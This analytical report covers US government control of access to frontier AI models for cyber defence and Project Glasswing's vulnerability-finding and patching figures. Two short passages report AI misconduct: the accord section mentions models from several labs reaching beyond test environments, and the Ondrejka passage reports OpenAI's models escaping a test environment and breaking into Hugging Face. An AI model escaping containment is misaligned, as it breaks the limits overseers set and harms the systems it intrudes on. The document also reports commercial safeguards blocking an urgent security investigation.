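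OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that CAISI ran further tests before the release and that OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Most patches take longer than 13 days, so the delay is easier to justify as time for the government to test the safeguards than as a head start for the 20 partners.

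### The clearinghouse, and a framework nobody outside can read

The clearinghouse was due on 2 July, and the White House launched it about two weeks later under the name Gold Eagle. On 17 July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that, according to two people familiar with the matter, the administration was now deciding which companies and other organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice for Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' AI releases.

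One of CNBC's sources connected this new control with Gold Eagle. According to Quartz's (2026) account of the CNBC report, the programme would create a central government body with the authority to decide which partners get new models. Under the executive order, however, the clearinghouse deals only with vulnerabilities and patches. Partners are chosen under the voluntary framework, and developers are supposed to share in the choice. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* states flatly that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists now require government approval. Both articles depend on CNBC's report, so neither adds independent evidence to its anonymous sources. Since October, practice has been closer to the order's wording, at least at Anthropic, which reviews applicants for its top access tier jointly with the US government.

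The framework came close to its deadline of 1 August. On 4 August the White House met AI companies to discuss the finished version, according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*. The government has not published it. The most specific description is second-hand. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), a sharply opinionated article, passes on what three sources told Axios:

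- The framework applies to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and exempts open-source ones.
- The government keeps a model under review in a secure environment, and the developer's own employees can make only limited use of it for 30 days.
- Both the framework and the tests remain classified.

If the second point is right, taking part is a heavy burden on developers, because they use their newest models in their own work. The exemption for open-source models would matter more to defenders. Developers can't recall an open-source model once people have downloaded it, so others would most need time to prepare for this kind of release. An exemption may still be realistic, since many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that have little reason to submit them to the NSA. But the scheme would then not cover one of the main ways attackers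 could get a comparable capability.

In July the Congressional Research Service had identified three ways a voluntary scheme could fall short: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to reveal the risks. Because the framework is classified, outsiders can't check whether it has any of these problems.

### Has a voluntary scheme become a form of approval?

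Critics began making this charge within days of the June directive. Insurance Journal (2026) observed that the executive order had disclaimed any licensing regime for AI models and that the administration then moved to create one. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily to limit GPT-5.6 but is certain that the company had noticed what happened to Anthropic. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had described the order as "voluntary in form" before the directive showed what the alternative might be.

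After a source told Axios that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to the clause that rules out licensing.

As a statement of law, this seems right about GPT-5.6. The government made a request, and OpenAI itself described its cooperation as voluntary, as Fortune (2026) noted. But the clause offers little reassurance, because the government withdrew Fable 5 under export control powers that the clause doesn't touch. A developer that receives a request has to consider the chance that a directive will follow. Suppose that accepting a delay costs the company *w*, that refusing leads to a forced withdrawal with probability *p*, and that a withdrawal costs *L*. The company does better to accept whenever

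*w* < *pL*.

Before 12 June, a developer might have put the chance of having to withdraw a released model near zero. Two weeks later, OpenAI could not. The loss from a withdrawal would also plainly be large, since it would cut off customers who already relied on the model. OpenAI therefore had reason to take the government's request seriously even without a threat.

At the time, Anthropic wrote that it had restored Mythos 5 "following the US government's approval", and Altman told his staff that the government was approving customers. "Approval" is a fair word, whatever the legal position, because Anthropic had to comply with the directive and OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.6 only after officials had finished reviewing it.

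Both cases predate the framework, however, so they are better evidence of how the government behaves without agreed rules than of how the framework works. OpenAI made a similar point in June, when it said it hoped the limited preview would lead to a repeatable process for future releases. No developer is publicly known to have declined a review or a request to limit access, released its model anyway, and suffered no consequences. Such a case would be the clearest evidence that the framework is voluntary.

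An informal approval may be worse for everyone than a formal one. A licensing law would normally specify who decides, by what standard and by what date, and a company could challenge a refusal in court. In June, OpenAI, the 20 partners and the customers left off the list had none of these protections. This difference explains why Anthropic could object to the directive and still ask for binding regulation. Others want the government to step back. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned that the administration was departing "at our peril" from its strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Unpredictability was probably the worst part of the summer for defenders, because a security team can plan around a fixed 30-day wait but not around suddenly losing a model on a Friday evening.

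### Do unpublished criteria favour large companies?

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership of the trusted partner programme may be among the most sought-after in corporate America, and reports widespread confusion about it outside the administration. John Coleman, a lawyer at the free-speech group FIRE, had raised the same problem in The National in June, asking, "What factors are they using?"

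Secret criteria can favour large companies without anyone intending it. A small software firm could read public criteria and apply, but when they are secret, it has to find out whom to ask, which is much easier for a company with a Washington office and existing contacts. In June, Amazon's chief executive took a concern to White House officials and the government acted on it the same day, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington until officials had no more questions. A developer with 30 employees probably could not afford to keep experts there, and it may not know that its model is covered unless it asks the NSA.

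The lists are weaker evidence of favouritism. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were large, according to Chatham House, but a neutral official trying to protect as many people as possible might have picked the same ones. Anthropic had used similar reasoning to choose its Glasswing partners. The order also includes rural hospitals and community banks among those it is meant to help. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials chose big suppliers for good reasons or because they were well connected.

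There are reasons for some of the secrecy. If the government published its benchmark, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which capabilities worry the NSA. Attackers could use a public list of partners to choose which accounts to steal. But the government could publish the criteria for becoming a partner, a contact address and a deadline for decisions without revealing the tests or the partners' names. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish who may apply for most of their access tiers.

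### The White House Accord

The administration took a different approach on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that each company should establish. The company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator should each check that these controls work, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this. The commitments came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test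 environment.

The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and agree with it on what to examine. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), saw a reversal from June, when the president ordered a scheme for the government itself to scrutinise models. The accord and the June order can coexist because they deal with different risks. The order covers what other people might do with a model and who should have it first, while the accord mainly concerns what a model might do while the developer is still responsible for it. None of the accord's four layers gives defenders any access.

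At first the accord had no dates. The companies and the administration agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired an outside auditor, and announced a process for introducing the controls |
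| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for its controls in place; convened the board committee to review compliance |

The companies only "aim" to hold the board meetings on time. Four weeks is also very little time for a company that has never had an auditor to hire one. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators in November, which gives it an advantage if their work counts for this purpose. An auditor hired on 31 December could hardly have examined much by the end of January, so the first board reviews will probably cover plans more than results.

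The administration has also begun to consider what should come next. On 4 October, Trump announced an interagency task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, so the period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force has asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess the risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity, and in the control of models and accountability for them. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

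## Which organisations and countries had to wait?

CISA, the US cyber defence agency, had no access to Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Security teams at banks, power plants and other infrastructure look to CISA for threat intelligence and advice on what to fix first. Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still had no access, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model's capabilities. The NSA was already using the model, and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

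Anthropic and CISA declined to comment on why CISA had to wait. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, which may have slowed it down. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused in February to remove safeguards against use in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The dispute did not keep every agency out, since the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used the model.

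Other civilian agencies were also waiting. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said many agencies' chief information officers were "arbitrarily blocked" from the model while private companies used it. Several sources blamed the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director for telling them almost nothing. Another said the office had lobbied for wider access in some cases. Anthropic held its own briefings for the chief information officers in early May.

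CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, about nine weeks after the first companies, but still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reports that officials had been discussing whether CISA should use the model to scan all federal agencies' networks. By early July, a CISA team that tests other agencies' security was using the model to scan government code. NDTV's *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*, a Reuters report, says the team had found a large number of vulnerabilities, but Reuters could not establish how serious they were.

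CISA's delay in getting access probably did some harm, because software makers that scan their own products won't find flaws in code the government wrote for itself. CISA could have started scanning that code in April. But staff cuts may have hurt the agency more than the wait did. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source says the cuts made it harder for companies to know whom at CISA to share threat intelligence with.

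### A promise to national security staff

On 5 June, while CISA was still waiting, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". They had 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt new models from several suppliers. The memorandum makes no such commitment for hospitals, water companies or civilian agencies with no national security role.

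The memorandum could also cause national security staff to lose a supplier. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that their missions depend on. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although waivers of up to a year are possible. Insisting on limits to military use, as Anthropic did in February, might conflict with these rules.

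Two months later, Ondrejka (2026) argued in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that the people defending American networks still could not use the best models when they needed them. He is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which makes planning software for military commands, and he declares a commercial interest in the access rules he proposes. His main example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The company's security team tried to investigate with commercial AI services, but the services' safeguards blocked the work because it involved attack commands and malicious code. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it ran itself, and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

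This is good evidence that ordinary safeguards can hinder an urgent investigation. It is weaker evidence about the military, since Hugging Face is a private company and the NSA had been using Mythos Preview since April. OpenAI already had a programme that relaxed safeguards for verified defenders, but an organisation that applies only after it discovers an intruder may get an answer too late. Security teams can avoid this by getting verified in advance or keeping an open-weight model ready. Ondrejka concedes that verified access also carries risks because intruders can steal credentials.

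### What regulators told the banks

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of the largest American banks to the Treasury to make sure they were taking precautions. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that regulators classify all the summoned banks as systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could threaten the wider financial system. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

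JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners, but by mid-May other large US banks had the model too. They were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had found in their systems, according to a Reuters report cited in Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026).

Banks in the euro area had no access to Mythos Preview. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, told them that this was "not an excuse for inaction". In the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), an interview published on 13 May, he said they should hurry because the model could find and exploit flaws on its own at great speed, combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and use a patch to work out how to attack machines that lacked it. He expected others to get such capabilities soon. Later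 that month, the ECB's outgoing vice-president, Luis de Guindos, said that euro area banks were broadly not ready, according to CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks*.

In a letter of 7 July, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), the chair of the ECB's supervisory board then told the heads of the largest euro area banks to submit an action plan by 31 October. The plans had to cover faster patching, better monitoring and checks on outside suppliers, followed by longer-term work such as replacing old systems. Banks also had to promptly address weaknesses revealed by earlier inspections and a 2024 stress test. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February 2027.

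The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on financial firms' computer systems, gives the ECB legal backing for these demands, but it does not entitle a bank to use a foreign company's model. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) criticises European supervisors for demanding better defences from banks without being able to provide the tool. The criticism is fair when applied to finding flaws in software that a bank wrote for itself, because American banks could check theirs with Mythos Preview. It is weaker for the rest of the letter, since a bank doesn't need a restricted model to fix a weakness that an inspector reported two years ago.

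The British authorities asked for much the same. In May the FCA, which regulates financial firms, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They told firms to prepare to fix many more vulnerabilities at once, make sure their boards understood the risk, and consider whether they had suitable insurance. The authorities said the statement introduced no new expectations.

### Power, water and hospitals

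Few suppliers of power, water or healthcare got into Glasswing before it expanded in June, eight weeks after it was announced. Anthropic said further expansions would also prioritise essential infrastructure.

Some of these organisations needed people to fix known weaknesses more urgently than they needed access to the model. Nextgov/FCW, a news site on government technology, reported that CISA was still finding the controls of water systems exposed on the internet while intruders were hacking systems in several states. A utility doesn't need an AI model to know that it should disconnect these controls or put them behind a secure login, but it does need someone with the time and knowledge to make the change. The White House has started a six-month pilot in Texas, Project Watershed 250, to stress-test water utilities' security, and Nextgov/FCW reports that it could become a template for protecting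 other water providers.

### Access outside the United States

UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview by April. This helped the British government understand the danger, but it did not let British banks or hospitals use the model to scan their own systems.

The European Union's talks with Anthropic over access for European banks had stalled by 22 May, according to ActuIA, which cites the news site Crypto Briefing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly had the model by early June, but TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026) reported on 8 July that the banks still had no access. Yellow's *ECB Summons 111 Eurozone Banks Over Claude Mythos Cyber Risks* reports that the French developer Mistral AI was in talks to offer European banks its own tool for finding flaws.

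Japan may have moved faster. In May, AllMind's *ECB's Elderson urges euro area banks to quickly prepare for Mythos* reported that the country's largest banks were expected to get access soon, but this brief news summary does not establish that they did. Anthropic did not list the countries its June expansion covered, so it is unclear from the announcement whether India, for example, was included.

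Access to models still depended on nationality after an organisation joined Glasswing. American organisations were the first to regain Mythos 5, in June, and the only ones to get Mythos 5.1 in September. A foreign company that joined in June could therefore still lack the newest model three months later.

Without Mythos Preview, euro area banks could still use other strong models. Any customer could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from late April, and verified defenders met fewer refusals. The banks were therefore at a disadvantage mainly in the most advanced work, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable, and in searches where Mythos Preview would have found flaws that other models missed.

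Governments could share warnings more widely than Anthropic could share its model. The ECB's letter refers banks to advice from cyber agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore, and to a joint statement from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and New Zealand. Britain's NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". This advice was useful to organisations outside Glasswing, because they would have to install a large number of patches for the flaws that partners found.

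### What could organisations do without access?

Most of the ECB's recommendations apply equally to a hospital or a factory, and few of them depend on having a restricted model:

| Measure | How it helps |
|---|---|
| List all systems and software, and disconnect whatever doesn't need the internet | Leaves fewer flaws within an attacker's reach |
| Scan in-house code with a public AI model, with a person checking the results | Finds some flaws before attackers do |
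| Plan for emergency patches, and write them into contracts with IT suppliers | Shortens the time between a patch's release and its installation |
| Use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password | Makes a stolen password less useful |
| Divide the network into separate parts and keep thorough logs | Slows an intruder down and helps staff notice the attack |
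| Practise restoring systems from backups | Limits the damage if an attack succeeds |

The last three measures are especially valuable against zero-days, because they don't depend on a patch. Scanning with a public model is worth trying, but it may miss vulnerabilities that a stronger model would find.

Elderson wanted banks to fix even minor vulnerabilities right away, because a model can combine several of them into a serious attack. That makes sense for a single flaw, but a team with hundreds to fix can't treat them all as urgent. The ECB gave more practical advice in its July letter, telling banks to start with systems that face the internet and then move on to critical internal ones. A hurried patch can also break the system it is meant to protect, so the British regulators asked firms to manage that risk while they speed up.

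Before they had access to the model, some federal technology chiefs also worked with industry to speed up their patching, get vulnerability reports as early as possible, and automate more of the repairs, according to Defense One. This work would still be useful once they got access, since they would then have more flaws to fix.

### Should software makers come first?

Anthropic chose most of its partners because their code runs on many machines. If a software maker releases a patch for a flaw on 10 million machines, and 70% of them install it before attackers can exploit the flaw, that one partner has protected 7 million machines, far more than any hospital or water company could. This is a strong argument for favouring software makers when there are only 50 places.

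The other 3 million machines may be worse off, however. Elderson says that turning a patch into an attack used to take weeks and now takes hours or less. The machines that stay unpatched longest are often old ones in places such as hospitals and factories, where an update may mean stopping essential work or where the maker no longer provides updates. Giving makers early access without helping these operators can therefore shift some of the danger onto the operators, who are least able to deal with it.

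Software makers also can't fix everything. They don't see the code that a bank or a government department wrote for itself, and they can't disconnect a customer's water pumps from the internet. US banks and CISA found weaknesses in their own systems, which suggests that operators had plenty to find.

It was still reasonable to start with the makers, because their patches take time to reach users and everyone else's work partly depends on them. But operators needed help at the same time, and much of it could be ordinary and carry little risk of misuse. They needed advance notice of large batches of patches, staff to install them, and money to replace systems that nobody can update. The ECB recommends extra protection for old systems that a bank can't replace. Operators could have begun this work in April without using Mythos Preview.

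### Is admission enough?

An organisation can get access and still lack the people to use it. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, warns that being admitted by a vendor does not make a business ready for cyber AI. One of Defense One's sources called access "not some magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to check the flaws the model reported and decide what to do about them. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, expected "a training curve".

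Early access might achieve little on its own. A hypothetical hospital with 400 known vulnerabilities and enough staff to fix 20 a week already has 20 weeks of work. If a new model finds another 100, the hospital has 25 weeks of work and is no safer until staff fix some of them. The model helps if it shows that a few of the 500 are far more dangerous than the rest, or if it writes patches that staff can check and install faster than they could write and install their own. If it does neither, the hospital might benefit more from hiring another technician.

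CISA's experience suggests that a specialist team can start quickly. Its staff, who already tested other agencies' security, were scanning government code within about four weeks of getting Mythos Preview. But the agencies that own the code still have to fix the flaws. CISA was also trying to rebuild, with roughly 250 prospective employees awaiting clearance, according to Nextgov/FCW.

Before admitting an organisation, a developer could ask who will check the findings, how quickly the organisation can install an urgent patch, and whether it knows what software it runs. Admitting only organisations with good answers would again favour large companies, because a rural hospital would probably fail on all three questions. The developer would do better to use the answers to decide what kind of help to offer. A well-staffed software maker can use the model directly, while a hospital may benefit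 more from a security firm that runs the model and then fixes what it finds.

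## What did defenders find and fix?

Anthropic has published two sets of results from Project Glasswing, which press accounts often combine. The partners searched their own software with Claude Mythos Preview and had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four ratings, by 22 May 2026. Separately, Anthropic used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it found 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, attributes more than 23,000 findings to Glasswing, but that total covers only the open-source search and includes less serious flaws.

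Anthropic's wording may have added to the confusion. At the start of its May update, Anthropic credits the 10,000 flaws to itself and its partners together. Later in that update, and again in its June announcement, it credits the partners alone.

### The partners' own software

Most partners found hundreds of serious flaws each in the first month. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

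Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Of these results, this is the closest to a controlled comparison, because Mozilla tested the same browser both times. Opus 4.6 also searched first and presumably found some of the easier flaws, which makes the increase more impressive. But Anthropic doesn't report how much time and computing power went into each search, and a bigger search could explain part of the difference.

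Other companies besides Palo Alto Networks also released more patches than usual. Microsoft expected its releases to "continue trending larger for some time", and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Not all of this was due to Mythos Preview. Microsoft, for example, has its own AI system for finding flaws, MDASH, which CyberScoop mentions alongside Glasswing.

These figures all come from Anthropic's account of its partners' work. Anthropic says it can't give full details until users have installed the patches, which is reasonable. But it didn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed or who had rated their severity. The 10,000 figure is good evidence that the model finds many flaws, but much weaker evidence of how much safer the software became.

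OpenAI's partners have published less, but one of them, CERT Polska, found six flaws in MikroTik's routers, and MikroTik released fixes. OpenAI has also published a search of its own, a mid-October run of an unreleased cybersecurity model on the Linux kernel. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the run found 2,300 candidate bugs and reproduced 1,700 of them. The run also produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, for about $1.2 million in credits. OpenAI says it is reporting the bugs and submitting patches, starting with the most critical, but the figures so far don't show how many bugs have been fixed.

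### The open-source figures in May

The open-source search is better documented because Anthropic published a count for each stage between discovery and patch. The counts for the serious flaws on 22 May were as follows.

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 6,202 | Every flaw that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, whether or not anyone had checked it |
| 1,752 | Those among the 6,202 that a security firm, or occasionally Anthropic, had assessed |
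| 1,587 | Real flaws among the 1,752 (90.6%) |
| 1,094 | Flaws among the 1,752 that the assessors also rated high or critical (62.4%) |
| 530 | High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers |
| 75 | Flaws among the 530 that maintainers had patched (14%) |

Anthropic used the 62.4% to estimate how many of all the flaws would turn out to be serious:

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870,

or "nearly 3,900", as the company put it. The estimate assumes that the 4,450 flaws nobody had assessed resemble the 1,752 that somebody had. If the firms started with the findings that looked most convincing, the real number is lower.

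The 530 reported flaws include 175 that Anthropic had sent to maintainers unchecked, so the 530 are not simply a subset of the 1,094. Only the model had rated the severity of those 175.

Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches (6%). Anthropic calls the reported flaws "disclosed". Coopersmith (2026) points out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, that "disclosed" here means "reported to maintainers", not "made public".

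Subtracting the serious flaws from these totals leaves 1,066 less serious ones, of which maintainers had patched 22, or 2%. Maintainers may have fixed the serious flaws first. But nobody had checked most of the less serious reports before Anthropic sent them, so some maintainers may have been slow because they had to check the reports themselves.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most of the 90 days that maintainers normally get had not yet passed. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed a few patches. And Mythos Preview was adding reports to a system that was already overloaded.

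### The figures in November

The patched share has since doubled. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patches among 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects. The table compares figures for all severities on both dates. Its May figure for confirmed flaws comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

| Stage, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
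|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security firms | about 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The 12% patched share is comparable to May's 6%, but not to the 14%, which covered only serious flaws. Between the two dates, Anthropic's count of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week, while maintainers patched about 23 a week. The number of reported flaws without a known patch therefore rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460, even though a larger share had been patched.

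The share also mixes old reports with new ones. Some maintainers have had a report since spring, while others got theirs days before the November count. A fairer measure would be

*P*₉₀ = (reports patched within 90 days) / (all reports at least 90 days old),

because a burst of new reports would not pull it down. Anthropic does not include this figure in its headline counts.

Part of the improvement comes from a smaller denominator. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals, including the number of reported flaws, fell between October and November because Anthropic found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them, along with some reports it had withdrawn.

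### Why fixing lags behind finding

By November, security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers. About 28,000 were still waiting to be reviewed or sent. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) still identifies human capacity to check findings as the bottleneck.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog. His estimate, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, assumed that Anthropic would keep sending reports at the same pace, 1,596 in roughly 60 days. Since then, the models have added almost 15,000 candidate flaws, while Anthropic's count of reported flaws has grown by only about 3,500. Many of the candidates will turn out to be duplicates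 or harmless, but someone still has to check them.

In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. Somebody else may find a flaw before Anthropic reports it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These fixes help users, but they also show that other people can find the flaws Anthropic has not yet reported, and some of those people may be attackers.

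Maintainers are the next constraint, and by May some had asked for bugs to be reported more slowly. Anthropic said that month that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only bugs that had already been patched, so it leaves out the slow cases.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, enrolled in OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October to scan projects that ask for it. On 5 November, one automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that he spread the 45 reports over several days to soften the impact on his team, and that he found them far too long. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Forty-one of the reports described real problems, and eleven of those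 were still open when he wrote. curl has an active team and a full-time lead developer, so a project that one volunteer looks after in the evenings would probably take much longer to handle as many reports.

Maintainers have also received duplicate reports. Anthropic had sent them nearly 5,000 unchecked reports by early October, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). In November, Anthropic counted 3,225 after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings, so maintainers had probably received well over a thousand reports they didn't need.

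Anthropic's count of 629 tracks fixes only as far as the maintainer's release, and the patches still have to reach users after that. In mid-October, for example, Linux developers fixed a serious kernel flaw that an Anthropic researcher had reported. Most people get Linux through a distribution, a packaged version that another organisation maintains. On 31 October, two of the largest distributions, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable, according to Hackaday. Users who knew about the flaw could disable the affected feature in the meantime.

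### Companies that fix their own code

Patching is much faster when the same organisation finds the flaw and owns the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches Anthropic knew of in November, and the customers were using an ordinary public model. A company can assign an employee to a flaw in its own code the same day, without having to report it to someone else, wait for a reply, or agree on a publication date.

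Anthropic doesn't report how many flaws the 2,100 patches left unfixed, or how serious they were, so the share these companies patched is unknown. The companies also chose to scan their code, which suggests they were ready to act on the results. Still, the difference fits Anthropic's explanation that open-source fixes are slower because they usually depend on volunteers. It also suggests that a partner like Mozilla can turn early access into fixes more easily than an outside group that searches other people's software.

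If this is right, funding maintainers may protect more people than searching for more flaws. The Atlantic Council points to $12.5 million in grants that the Linux Foundation announced in March 2026 to help maintainers sort reports and fix flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others provided the money. In June, Anthropic said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards reporting them, fixing them and getting patches to users.

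OSS Scanner partly works against that aim because it leaves maintainers to check findings that no human has reviewed. Only projects that opt in receive these reports, and curl's team had wanted them. There is also some evidence that the unreviewed findings are good. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that of 97 serious findings, 85 met the criteria for reporting, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid. Pogorelec also reports praise from the OpenSSL project.

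### Disputes over severity

Anthropic's figures for serious flaws start from the model's own ratings. Security firms and maintainers have since rated some of the same flaws, and how reliable the model looks depends quite a bit on which group's ratings are used.

On Anthropic's November dashboard, the firms gave 88% of 1,868 flaws the same severity rating as Claude. They agreed less often when Claude rated a flaw critical, keeping that rating for 170 of 302 flaws (56%) and lowering most of the others to high.

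This comparison probably makes the model's severity ratings look more accurate than they are. It covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to serious ones, so a flaw that a firm downgraded to low is less likely to be included. In May, when Anthropic counted everything the firms had assessed, the firms had confirmed a high or critical rating for only 69% of the real flaws that Mythos Preview had rated that way.

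Maintainers disagree with the model more often. In September, Garrity looked at the flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while maintainers put only 51.3% there. Anthropic replies that maintainers often apply rules specific to their project, which Claude doesn't know when it rates a flaw. A flaw in a component that attackers can't normally reach may look critical in the code but be trivial in practice. Garrity criticised Anthropic for publishing ratings without the measurements behind them, so outsiders can't tell why the ratings differ.

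The curl team disputed whether most of the findings were vulnerabilities at all. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings low severity and one medium, so it had not exaggerated their severity much. Stenberg's team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but that the scanner labeled findings as vulnerabilities far too readily. He added that curl had recently tightened its criteria for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains the low confirmation rate.

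These labels affect the order in which people fix things, so an exaggerated "critical" can leave a more dangerous flaw waiting.

### Were there only 217 fixes?

The harshest published assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity. It reports that by November Anthropic had 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes (about 0.6%), just 15 more than two months earlier. Poireault's article repeated the figure of 217 fixes.

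Garrity's count of 217 patches is too low. It comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each flaw but gives details only after the flaw's disclosure period ends. Anthropic's own total was 629 patches. Garrity counted another 4,866 entries as reported but not fixed. Adding the 217 gives 5,083, almost exactly the number of flaws Anthropic says it has reported, so about 400 of the entries that look unfixed probably have patches. Outsiders can't check those patches yet, which is a fair complaint. Garrity had found the same kind of gap in September, when Anthropic claimed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202.

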